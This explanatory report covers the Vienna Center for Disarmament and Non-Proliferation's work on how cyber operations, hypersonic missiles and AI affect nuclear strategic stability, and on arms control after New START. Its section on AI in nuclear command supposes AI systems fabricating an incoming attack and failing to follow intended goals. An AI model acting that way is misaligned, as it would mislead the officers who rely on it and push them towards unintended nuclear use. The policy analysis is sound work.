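# The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation on emerging technologies and strategic stability

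## What the VCDNP is and the problem it works on

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) is a non-governmental organisation that studies nuclear weapons policy, trains diplomats, and brings officials and experts together in public events and closed-door meetings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear programmes are not diverted to weapons, and the organisation that monitors the world for nuclear test explosions are also based in Vienna, and much of the Center's research and teaching concerns their work. Since 2020 it has also studied whether cyber operations, hypersonic missiles, artificial intelligence (AI) and new kinds of spacecraft make nuclear war more likely, and what governments could agree to do about it.

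The Austrian Foreign Ministry started the Center. The idea came out of the 2010 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to Vindobona's *Vienna as a Global Hub for Disarmament Diplomacy* (2026). The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together called the P5) and commits its other members not to have nuclear weapons. According to VCDNP's *CNS and the Austrian Foreign Ministry launch the Vienna Center* (2010), the ministry announced in October 2010 that its partner would be the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a research centre at a graduate school in Monterey, California. The Austrian foreign minister hosted the opening ceremony on 25 February 2011.

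CNS has run the VCDNP ever since, so the Center is the Vienna branch of an American institute. The graduate school, now the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, is closing its teaching programmes. Its trustees voted in August 2025 to end all in-person degrees, and the last online master's courses will wind down in August 2027. Middlebury College, the school's parent, has announced that CNS will continue as part of the college, with Vienna as one of the four CNS locations.

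Elena Sokova, the executive director, worked in the Soviet and then Russian foreign ministry from 1981 to 1992. She was the Center's first director, from 2011 to 2015, then spent four years as deputy director of CNS and returned to lead the Center in June 2019. Nonproliferation.eu's *Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* lists several other former officials on the staff. Nikolai Sokov, who has analysed the end of the US-Russian treaties for the Center, took part in the START I and START II arms negotiations while at the foreign ministry in Moscow. Angela Kane was the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Sarah Case Lackner, a physicist, worked at the US State Department and then at the IAEA. These careers matter because the Center depends on rival governments being willing to send people to its meetings.

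The VCDNP's description of itself has no list of donors, and Vindobona mentions only a broad coalition of them. The thanks at the end of individual projects are more informative:

- The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, paid for the annual workshop for diplomats in March 2026, as VCDNP's *Multilateral Diplomacy and Nuclear Governance in an Era of Rapid Global Change* (2026) acknowledges.
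- Canada's foreign ministry funded VCDNP's *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.
- The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, supported and collaborated on Lackner and Kara's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025).

The Frontier Model Forum supported the report, which is about risks from products made by the Forum's own members. One of the report's recommendations is a standing channel of communication between those companies and the people who protect nuclear sites.

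Austria's political contribution to the Center is easier to see than its financial one. The Austrian foreign ministry founded the Center and gave its patronage to the fifteenth anniversary in March 2026. Austria is also a leading supporter of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a complete ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Center describes its analysis as independent, and its proposals on nuclear risk would be of little use if the nuclear-armed states doubted that independence.

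### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. Suppose that two hostile states have 100 nuclear missiles each, and that a surprise attack by either would leave the other with only 10. (These invented numbers ignore the missiles the attacker uses up.) A leader who strikes first can expect up to 10 missiles in return, rather than the 100 that could arrive if the other side strikes first, so going first spares the country as many as 90 missiles. Both leaders know this, and each knows that the other does, so a faulty radar or an ambiguous military exercise may persuade one of them that an attack is coming and that they should fire first, even if neither wants a war.

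Now suppose 90 of the 100 missiles would survive, perhaps because most are on submarines that the enemy cannot find. A leader who strikes first would face up to 90 missiles, compared with up to 100 after waiting. Going first now gains very little, so a leader who gets a doubtful warning can wait and check it. The arsenals are the same size in both cases, but an attack could destroy less of each in the second.

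The same arithmetic applies to the arms-racing part of the definition. A state that wanted 90 missiles left after an attack would need to own 900 if only a tenth would survive. Its rival would see 900 missiles and have good reason to build more of its own. A state that can already count on 90 out of 100 surviving has much less need to build more.

Specialists call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack a second strike, and they disagree about how large it has to be. In November 2026 President Donald Trump said of nuclear weapons, "You only need about ten". On that view the first version of the example is safer than it looks, because ten nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe for any country and no sane leader would invite them. This is a good argument against attacking when there is no crisis. It is weaker in a crisis, when a leader convinced that the enemy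 is about to fire expects to suffer ten explosions by attacking first and a hundred by waiting.

Surviving missiles are also useless if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. If an attacker could cut those communications, a state with 90 surviving missiles might be able to launch only 10, or none. New technology could reduce the number of weapons a state can rely on after an attack, for example through a cyber operation against a command network, a missile that arrives with less warning or a spacecraft that approaches an early-warning satellite. It could also make a leader believe the number had fallen when it had not, which would be just as dangerous in a crisis.

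Governments have a few remedies. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, usually with ways to check that the parties keep them. In the example, it might hold both sides at 100 missiles and let inspectors count them. Risk reduction means steps, such as a hotline between leaders or advance notice of test launches, that make unintended war less likely without changing the size of arsenals. Both states would keep their 100 missiles, but the faulty radar would be less likely to start a war. A confidence-building measure is an agreed exchange of information or contact that lets each side see that the other is not preparing an attack.

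The VCDNP cannot adopt any of these itself, but it can bring people together, often in unofficial dialogues, to work out what their governments might accept. A Track 1.5 dialogue mixes officials with outside experts, and a Track 2 dialogue has outside experts only. Since nobody is negotiating for a state, participants can try out an idea and drop it with little consequence. For the same reason, it is hard to show that such a meeting changed anything.

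### The end of the treaties

For decades the United States and Russia relied on arms control treaties to keep their competition predictable. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all of their nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Such missiles based in Europe could reach their targets within minutes. The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia denied the accusation.

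That left New START, which the two countries signed in 2010. It allowed each of them 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (roughly, those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers), 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those out of service. According to *Nukes Without Limits?*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, the two sides made eighteen inspection visits a year, regularly exchanged data and took their disputes to a standing commission. They also promised not to interfere with the satellites and other sensors they used to watch each other's forces.

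Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2021, Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to the single five-year extension that the treaty allowed. In February 2023, a year into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation, although Moscow said it would stay within the numerical limits. For the treaty's last three years, neither side could verify those limits on the ground, and some critics called it a zombie. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

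Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's central limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but Washington had sent no formal reply by the day the treaty lapsed (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump wanted a new and better agreement. His officials said it should cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones New START left out, and address the growth of China's arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador answered that his country would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage and that the two largest nuclear powers had to cut first.

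Six days after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. The promise is unilateral, and inspectors cannot check it. Either side could exceed the limits without building new missiles, because both keep reserve warheads that would fit on their existing missiles. CFR cites estimates that the United States could deploy 1,900 more warheads this way within a decade, and Russia has the larger reserve. The loss of the promise about satellites is less conspicuous but bears more directly on new technology. CFR points out that if an early-warning satellite went blind today, intelligence analysts could suspect that an attack was under way.

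By December 2026 nothing had replaced New START. The nearest thing to a successor is a sentence in a declaration that Trump, Putin and China's President Xi Jinping issued after meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated the old formula that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps in the text towards limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders gave no timetable. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

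His deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, was blunter the next day. According to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), he said the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, but saw no grounds for saying that Russia would begin a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, with the United States alone or with China as well. He also thought it rash to define stability only in terms of nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapon were appearing. The VCDNP's technology work starts from a similar idea, though in a negotiation a longer agenda can also be a reason to put off agreement on any part of it.

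The older channels are working little better. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. It held one meeting with China on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to hold another because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2026 American and Chinese officials have talked quietly about an American allegation that China carried out a small nuclear test in 2020. The P5 have met occasionally since 2010 to explain their nuclear doctrines to one another, most recently in New York in October 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) notes that none of the five governments has described the result. Daryl Kimball, the association's executive director, argues in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that another risk dialogue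 is therefore nothing new, and that the P5 should freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor treaty.

AI nearly made it onto the agenda of the Shenzhen summit, or may have been discussed there privately. A week before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a Hong Kong newspaper's report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The Arms Control Association's list of the declaration's main points includes no such commitment.

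### The Center's work on technology

The VCDNP began working on new technologies through its work on deterrence. It held discussions on the subject from 2020 and ran a webinar series in 2021. Louis Reitmann, whose specialities include outer space security, joined in March 2022. Case Lackner, who now directs the Center's Emerging Technologies Programme, joined in September 2023.

Much of the programme's recent work on AI concerns nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft, sabotage and other crimes. This is a different problem from strategic stability, because an AI model that helps an intruder get into a power station does not change how many missiles would survive a first strike. In April 2025 the Center published *Past Present and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector*. In July and October the Center and the Frontier Model Forum held virtual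 meetings between AI developers and nuclear security specialists, which contributed to the report that Lackner and Kara published on 2 December. At the March 2026 workshop, more than 60 diplomats heard a briefing on how AI could help or harm nuclear security and verification.

The VCDNP's events in autumn 2026 included a workshop in Geneva on close approaches between spacecraft and a later briefing on the same subject at the United Nations. Between the two, on 15 October, it held an online workshop on how working with AI might affect the risk from insiders at nuclear sites. In November it launched *Outpacing the AI Cyber Threat*, a report on how the nuclear sector's regulation can keep up with attackers who use AI.

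## Cyber operations, hypersonic missiles and AI in nuclear deterrence

Sokova (2020), the Center's director, was most worried about cyber operations, AI and quantum technology in her July 2020 essay *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Weapons*. She argued that cyber threats to nuclear facilities and to NC3 were no longer theoretical, and cited an attack on an Indian nuclear power plant in October 2019. That attack did not affect the reactor, and it supports her claim only about nuclear facilities, because a power plant is not a military command network. She worried that AI, by giving a state a clearer picture of an enemy's movements, might tempt it to raise its alert level dangerously, or even to let a machine order a launch. That would revive the Cold War idea of a "dead hand", a system that retaliates even if the country's leaders are dead. Quantum technology might one day give missiles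 navigation that nobody can fool, and a leader with missiles that accurate might think a disarming first strike possible. But Sokova also thought AI could help verify arms control agreements.

### A survey of expert opinion

On 6 October 2020, Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt of Erasmus University Rotterdam presented the Center with a survey on cyber operations, AI and hypersonic weapons, which are missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. According to VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security* (2020), the survey covered 427 non-governmental experts and 14 members of policy elites in Europe. The vast majority of respondents considered all three technologies destabilising, and they ranked hypersonic weapons as the most disruptive. They did not expect any of the new weapons to replace nuclear ones, which are far more destructive.

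Onderco and Zutt explained the ranking in a commentary for the European Leadership Network (ELN), a think tank. The experts thought hypersonic missiles would leave a country too little time to interpret a warning and respond. Cyber operations came second, partly because interference with a warning system could accidentally turn a conventional war into a nuclear crisis.

The sample size is unclear. Onderco and Zutt's follow-up journal article, *Emerging technology and nuclear security*, reports a survey of 85 experts and interviews with 14 decision-makers. Perhaps they approached 427 people and 85 answered, a response rate of 20 per cent. If so, the people most worried about the technologies may also have been the most likely to reply.

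Even with a perfect sample, the survey could show only what specialists feared in 2020, not whether they were right, because nobody has experience of the wars in question. Their fears are still useful to know, since even mistaken fears can start a war. But the beliefs of leaders and generals matter most in a crisis, and most of the respondents were not leaders or generals.

The Center then covered the technologies one at a time in six weekly webinars, which VCDNP's *Deterrence and Emerging Technologies (DET) Webinar Series* (2021) lists as running from 29 September to 3 November 2021 with support from the Austrian foreign ministry. Andrew Futter, of the University of Leicester, opened the series by arguing that the world was entering a "Third Nuclear Age", in which conventional weapons would take over some of the roles of nuclear ones. He thought that a technology's effect often depends more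 on how governments perceive it than on what it can do. In VCDNP's *Deterrence Stability and the 21st Century Technology Boom* (2021), the most likely of his four scenarios is instability and an arms race, and the most dangerous is one in which some states gain a strategic advantage over the others. In the remaining two, restraint opens the way to disarmament, or the technologies themselves bring stability.

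A 2025 report from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, is a useful check on these fears. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, call the debate "both alarmist and unspecific" and complain that it dwells on machines that start nuclear wars by themselves. They locate the real danger in damage limitation, a strategy that aims to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do. A state can try to destroy those weapons before launch, shoot them down in flight or stop the launch order from getting through. Hypersonic missiles, cyber operations and AI could each help with at least one of these, and a rival that sees its second strike shrinking has a reason to build more missiles or to fire early. Even so, they think a surprise attack that disarmed the United States, Russia or China very unlikely, because missile submarines are so hard to find.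 (They ran a survey too, but with 25 respondents, so one changed answer would move a result by four percentage points.)

### Cyber operations against command systems

An intruder could interfere with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) at several points between the first sensor reading and the launch order. False data in the warning system could show an attack that is not happening, or a blank screen could look like the start of a real one. A leader with a few minutes to decide might fire in response. An intruder could also cut the links to the missile crews. Ellison and colleagues add that, over time, a state unsure of its warning system may enlarge its arsenal as insurance.

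Beyza Unal, then at the London think tank Chatham House, was more reassuring than Sokova about the likelihood of such an intrusion. According to VCDNP's *Deterrence in the Cyber Domain* (2021), she told the second webinar that all nuclear command systems, including those that are decades old, are well protected because their operators patch and modernise them.

The incidents that Ellison and colleagues list give her some support. In 2023 Russian hackers stole documents about a British nuclear base by breaking into a fencing company's systems, and in 2024 Iranian hackers got into an office network connected to an Israeli nuclear site. None of the listed incidents involved breaking into a network that carries launch orders. The closest case is an American campaign against North Korea's missile programme, whose missiles began failing in 2016. The campaign took years to prepare and seems to have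 combined sabotaged components with electronic interference, possibly with command systems. The Hague researchers conclude that in a first strike cyber operations would probably support a physical attack rather than replace one. That is reasonable, although the most successful intrusions are the least likely to become public.

Melissa Griffith, of the Wilson Center in Washington, explained why governments cannot simply deter cyberattacks as they deter nuclear ones. Nuclear deterrence has to prevent every attack. Cyberattacks are constant, so cyber deterrence has to work all the time, and some minor attacks will succeed without doing much damage. A bank can tolerate these more easily than a nuclear command network can, because a spy who is only copying files from the network may look like a saboteur preparing to shut it down. Unal warned that retaliating in kind could escalate a dispute, and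 that even naming the culprit carries some risk.

Less than five months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Oleg Shakirov, then at the Russian think tank PIR Center, said he thought American and Russian officials were making good progress in their talks on cyber issues. The Americans wanted to focus on practical problems such as ransomware, while the Russians also wanted general rules of behaviour.

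### Hypersonic missiles and entanglement

A ballistic missile follows an arc that computers can predict soon after launch. A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from its rocket and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at ten or more times the speed of sound. Satellites may detect the rocket's heat, but this does not reveal where the glider will go. Radars detect the glider later than they would a ballistic warhead, because it flies lower and stays below their horizon for longer. The country under attack therefore has less time to respond and does not know whether the missile is heading for a naval base or the capital. If the missile is dual-capable, meaning it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, the country also does not know which kind is coming. Ellison and colleagues fear that states will respond by planning to launch before the first missile lands, or by attacking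 first.

In VCDNP's *Nuclear-Conventional Entanglement and Advent of Hypersonic Weapons* (2021), an account of the fifth webinar, Dmitry Stefanovich of the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow thought that hypersonic missiles continue a trend that slower missiles began and do not radically change international security. He was concerned about accurate long-range conventional weapons of any speed. States developed these partly to rely less on nuclear weapons, but a conventional missile that can hit a building deep inside an enemy's territory can also hit a nuclear command centre.

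The problem is worse where nuclear and conventional forces or their support systems are mixed, which specialists call entanglement, because an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. Suppose one side in a conventional war destroys a radar to protect its bombers. If the radar is also used to detect nuclear missiles, the other side has lost part of its nuclear warning and cannot be sure that the attacker did not intend this. It may put its nuclear forces on alert, and the attacker may then read the alert as preparation for a nuclear strike, even if neither side planned to escalate.

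Peacetime deployments can be just as ambiguous. VCDNP's *Advanced Conventional Weapons and the Changing Nature of International Security*, a summary of an earlier seminar, cites Russia's Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. Western governments saw the deployment as a sign that Russia was relying more on nuclear weapons, while Russia described it as part of a move towards conventional deterrence.

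Stefanovich thought that conventional weapons might let a state keep fewer nuclear weapons and wait longer before using them, but that they also make the remaining ones look less secure. Russia therefore wanted its talks with the United States to cover conventional weapons with strategic effects as well as nuclear ones. He also presented Russia's new missiles as a response to American missile defences, which is Moscow's official argument.

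For Russia and the United States, his view of hypersonic missiles is more convincing than the survey's ranking. Neither country could stop a large attack by ordinary ballistic missiles, and greater speed does not help a missile find submarines. The loss of warning time matters more for command centres, which are few and mostly cannot move, and for countries with small arsenals and nuclear-armed neighbours.

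### AI in warning and command

At the third webinar, Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark pointed out that armed forces began to automate some targeting work in the 1960s. According to VCDNP's *Situational Awareness, Command, and Control* (2021), she thought that armed forces are interested in AI because it could give them a clearer view of the battlefield and faster reactions. She warned of an "algorithmic fog of war", in which AI adds its own errors and weaknesses and narrows the choices people can make.

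James Johnson, of the University of Aberdeen, described how this could lead to unintended nuclear use. Satellites and other sensors collect more data than officers can read in a crisis, so an AI system sorts it and reports what it finds. The officers have little time and tend to accept the report, a habit psychologists call automation bias. If the other side also uses AI, each side may react to the other's machines faster than people can follow. Johnson added that a terrorist group could feed false information into this process and push two nuclear-armed rivals towards war.

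A calculation with invented numbers shows why automation bias is so dangerous in a warning system. Suppose an AI system examines 10,000 suspicious readings a year and, on average, wrongly reports an attack in one of them. Its operators will see it give the right answer almost every day and will learn to trust it. But no country has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, so nearly every alarm the system raises will be false.

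Bode responded that human slowness is valuable because delay can keep a crisis from turning into a large war. She also rejected the idea that military AI is inevitable, because policymakers still decide where to use it.

### Technology as an aid to verification

The last webinar was about technology that could help arms control. According to VCDNP's *New Tools for Transparency, Verification, and Confidence Building* (2021), Alexander Graef, of a peace research institute in Hamburg, spoke about better sensors for flights under the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members photograph one another's territory from the air. The United States had left the treaty a year earlier, and Russia left the following month. Veronika Bedenko, of the Open Nuclear Network, described how commercial satellite images let small states and private researchers watch military sites that once only the great powers could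 see. Collecting these images does not require a treaty, as observation flights do.

William Moon, who had managed American programmes to secure nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union, presented a way to keep track of warheads without exposing secrets about them. The method came from a project led by CNS, the Center's parent institute, and used "hash codes", short strings of characters that a computer calculates from longer records. Anyone who has a record can repeat the calculation and compare the results, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the record. In principle, a state could hand over a code for each of its warheads and keep the records secret. If it later showed inspectors one record, they could check that nobody had altered it. The codes could not prove that the record was true when the code was made, or that the state had listed all its warheads, so inspectors would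 still need some access to the weapons or their storage sites.

### The 2024 panel and the "human in the loop"

The Center returned to AI in nuclear command on 21 March 2024, in a panel with the ELN. Alice Saltini, the ELN's research coordinator, presented a report from a project that the US State Department had supported. VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024) sets out her four problems with advanced AI in nuclear decisions:

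- AI models "hallucinate", or make things up, and in this setting they might make up an incoming attack.
- Nobody can fully trace how a deep-learning model reaches its answer.
- AI gives hackers more to attack, including the data on which a model relies.
- It is hard to make sure that an AI system follows the goals and values people intend.

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, proposed that the nuclear-weapon states should stop adding high-risk AI models to NC3 until they had agreed on a way to assess the risks. For other models, she wanted governments to discuss how to retain human control while outside experts worked on the technical details in Track 2 talks. The moratorium would be difficult to put into practice because governments would need to agree on what counts as high risk before they had finished the assessment framework. Saltini suggested that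 the preliminary framework in her report could supply the thresholds.

The panellists, all researchers rather than officials, then described the thinking in four of the P5. Nobody presented an American view.

- **United Kingdom:** Saltini said that Britain emphasises safety, legality and ethics. It wants AI to support decisions and keep adversaries from gaining an advantage, but has no interest in fully autonomous decision-making.
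- **China:** Fei Su, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), had found a surge of Chinese writing on AI in NC3 since 2017. Chinese experts agreed that AI should only support human commanders. The government also endorsed human control, but without mentioning nuclear weapons.
- **France:** Héloïse Fayet, of the French Institute of International Relations, said that officials thought the technology too new to judge. Think-tank experts opposed putting it into French NC3, but wondered how France should respond if its adversaries did so.
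- **Russia:** Shakirov, by then at Johns Hopkins University in the United States, knew of no formal Russian document on military AI. Russian specialists were interested in using it for the maintenance and security of nuclear forces. They accepted automation in early warning but wanted people to make the decisions.

All four speakers agreed that the P5 regard a fully automated nuclear launch as inconceivable. They also acknowledged that states mean different things by a "human in the loop". For example, one government might have its officers compare the raw data from satellites and radars before anyone alerts the president. Another might let an AI system combine the data, estimate a 97 per cent likelihood of attack and propose targets, leaving the president six minutes to say yes or no. In a third country, the leader might switch on an automatic retaliation system during a crisis and let it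 run if communications failed. All three governments could promise to keep a human in the loop, because a person makes a decision in each case.

Speakers at the fourth webinar in 2021, on the law and ethics of AI in conventional war, had already discussed this ambiguity. Frank Sauer, of the Bundeswehr University in Munich, argued that human control does not always require a person at the controls. In VCDNP's *AI on the Battlefield* (2021), he asks for control "by design", so that investigators can always trace a system's actions back to a person, and control "in use", so that the operator can foresee its effects. A frigate's defences might meet this standard while running briefly on their own in an empty stretch of sea, whereas a gun on a robotic tank in a city would need a person to control every step. Laura Bruun, of SIPRI, thought that the laws of war did not make clear what kind of human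 involvement is necessary. Thomas Hajnoczi, a former Austrian disarmament director, insisted that responsibility can never pass to a machine.

Sauer's test is harder to meet in nuclear warning than at sea. Operators can foresee how a system will behave if they have watched it in similar conditions, and nobody has watched an AI system during a nuclear attack.

### AI in nuclear command by 2026

China's official position became more specific in November 2024, when China and the United States pledged that AI would not replace human control over nuclear weapons. Ellison and colleagues count this as progress, although two months earlier China had declined to sign a broader plan on military AI that more than 60 countries supported.

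Outsiders have few ways to check the pledge. In February 2026 Lora Saalman of SIPRI published a survey of how far China, India and the United States have brought AI into their nuclear forces. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026), she found that the United States has historically published a great deal about its nuclear command system, while China and India have released little.

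The American debate was also no longer about whether to allow AI in NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that more than 60 specialists who met in Washington that month accepted that AI was already present in parts of the system. They distinguished eight uses, and thought that AI might carry less risk in weapons research but could carry extreme risk when it advises on launch decisions. One speaker defended delay in much the same terms as Bode had in 2021. By contrast, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy is "AI-first" and treats AI adoption as a race.

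The Federation of American Scientists also warns that AI could help an attacker find a rival's hidden weapons. Promises of human control do not address this danger, because a state might leave every launch decision to its president and still use AI to search for the other side's mobile missiles and submarines. If the search worked, or if the rival merely believed it did, the incentive to fire first would return.

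The Washington participants also wanted AI companies to refuse to let their models be part of nuclear launch authority. A dispute over other military uses suggests that this could be difficult. Anthropic, an American AI company, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a US appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026.

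### From arsenals to nuclear facilities

By then most of the VCDNP's own work on AI was about protecting nuclear materials and power stations. Sokova had discussed quantum technology in 2020 as an aid to missile navigation, but a VCDNP panel in April 2026 examined it in relation to the security of nuclear materials and facilities. The shift towards nuclear security suits the Center's funders and its ties to the IAEA, and governments may find the subject easier to discuss than their own nuclear forces.

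Case Lackner and Zarka (2025), in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, found that AI could give attackers new opportunities to reach nuclear facilities through their suppliers, but could also help defenders secure those suppliers. Lackner and Kara concluded in December 2025 that the most advanced models would mainly help attackers gather and analyse public information while choosing a target and planning an attack. Some of the experts they consulted questioned how much of this help was new, since older software can also sift large amounts of data.

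*Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2026), published the following month, covered networked sensors and similar equipment. These devices can warn operators that a pump is about to fail, but can also give hackers more ways in. The report advised facilities to make sure that digital systems cannot interfere with basic safety functions and that the plant can return to stable operation quickly after an incident, rather than continue trying to prevent every cyberattack.

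VCDNP's *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a June 2026 workshop started from the premise that AI is changing cybersecurity faster than traditional nuclear regulation can keep up. The Center's November report, *Outpacing the AI Cyber Threat*, is about the same problem.

This work is only indirectly relevant to deterrence. If saboteurs attacked a reactor during a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, the victim might blame its rival, which is the kind of escalation Johnson described in 2021. Only some of the defensive advice also applies to military systems. A power station can shut down safely during a cyberattack and restart the next day, but a nuclear command network has to keep working throughout because leaders may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

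## Reducing nuclear risk as the treaties ended

Most of the VCDNP's proposals on nuclear risk aim to make communication between adversaries routine, so that a leader who doubts a warning has a working line to ask the other side what is happening, and someone there to answer. The proposals are largely the work of Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator.

### Who met whom

The Center has hosted experts from rival states, but mostly at single events. VCDNP's *Senior Chinese, US and UK Experts Discuss Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) describes a panel on 18 July 2012. Ma Zhenggang, president of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, explained China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and Joe Cirincione, who headed an American foundation, spoke about US nuclear policy. Sokov was one of three discussants, with a professor from China's National Defense University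 and a British disarmament expert. The participants also discussed whether American missile defences would push China to modernise its nuclear forces. The Center does hold workshops every year, but these are for the Vienna diplomatic community. Forty-five people attended the June 2025 workshop, according to VCDNP's *Revitalising the Vienna Spirit* (2025).

Other organisations have run most of the unofficial dialogues between nuclear rivals in which the Center's staff have taken part. On 7 November 2019 Sokova, Sokov and their colleague Noah Mayhew went to Moscow for a Track 1.5 meeting in a series run by the Center's parent institute, CNS, and the Moscow research institute CENESS. Sokov wrote a discussion paper for the meeting about preventing a new missile race, according to VCDNP's *US-Russian Dialogue on Arms Control* (2019).

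The acknowledgements of *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (Sokov, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the Center's main report on the subject, contain the longest list of dialogues. The four authors thank the NATO-Russia, P5, US-Russia and US-China dialogues in which they take part, but they do not say who attended which meetings. Only Sokov works for the VCDNP. The four also interviewed senior American, British and Russian officials, but apparently no Chinese ones.

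There is no public evidence that the VCDNP runs a standing dialogue among American, Russian, Chinese and European experts. Its list of work on China consists of papers, talks and webinars. A confidential dialogue could exist, but Chinese or Russian officials might hesitate to treat the Center as a neutral host. According to VCDNP (2026), Sokova named the European Union and thirteen governments when she thanked the Center's donors in March 2026, including those of the United States and Britain but not Russia or China.

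Sokov has also written alongside an American and a Chinese expert. In *Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals* (Woolf, Sokov and Dai, 2024), all three assessed a proposal from their own country and criticised the other two proposals. They worked separately and did not reply to one another, according to the London think tank that published the report.

### Russia's missile freeze

Sokov's contribution was about Russia's proposal to freeze the deployment of missiles that the INF Treaty had banned. Russia made the proposal in September 2019, a month after the treaty ended, and revised it in October 2020 and December 2021. Sokov argued that a public proposal does not have to meet all of the other side's concerns, as long as it gives the two sides something to discuss. He thought the 2020 version perhaps did this and the 2021 version certainly did.

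VCDNP's *Assessing the Prospects for Russia's INF 2.0 Proposal* (2024) identifies promising features of the freeze Russia proposed. The freeze would have applied to both the Asian and European parts of Russia and covered the 9M729, the missile that the United States accused Russia of deploying in violation of the INF Treaty. Moscow was also ready to work out a way to verify the freeze. However, the proposal did not address China's large arsenal of similar missiles.

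Sokov thinks private talks in January 2022 showed some potential for a new treaty. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Russia had made its last offer while massing troops on Ukraine's border, so it is hard to know how much it wanted a missile agreement for its own sake.

A successor would now be harder to negotiate than the original treaty in the 1980s. Many more countries have such missiles, including members of NATO, so an agreement between Washington and Moscow would leave out a large part of the problem. NATO plans to deploy only conventional ones, whereas Russia has not ruled out nuclear warheads. Governments have also become more interested in having the missiles. By October 2024 the United States had taken some to Denmark and the Philippines for exercises and agreed to periodic deployments in Germany, and Russia had announced that it would resume production. *Lamentations for the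 New START Treaty are immaterial* (Baev, 2026) points out that Russia had twice used its new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, by January 2026.

### Why counting missiles no longer works

The biggest obstacle to future treaties is that so many missiles are now dual-capable, meaning they can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Cold War negotiators could assume that a long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead. Missiles and their launchers are large and hard to hide, so the two sides limited those, which also limited the nuclear weapons ready for use.

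A limit on dual-capable missiles is either too loose to restrain a country's nuclear force or too tight for the country to accept. Suppose a country has 300 of these missiles and 60 nuclear warheads to put on them. Inspectors who count the missiles will still find 300 if the country doubles its warheads to 120. A treaty could cap the missiles at 60, but the country would then have to scrap 240 that it wants for conventional war.

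Sokov concludes that future limits will have to apply to the warheads themselves, including those in storage. No treaty has verified a country's whole stockpile. Verification is difficult because warheads are small, governments keep their designs and locations secret, and an inspector would have to establish that none were missing from the declaration. The hash codes in the Center's 2021 webinar were one attempt to make this easier. Amy Woolf, the American who wrote the 2024 report, suggested a more modest start, in which each side would tell the other where its storage sites are and how many warheads are at each site, without inspections.

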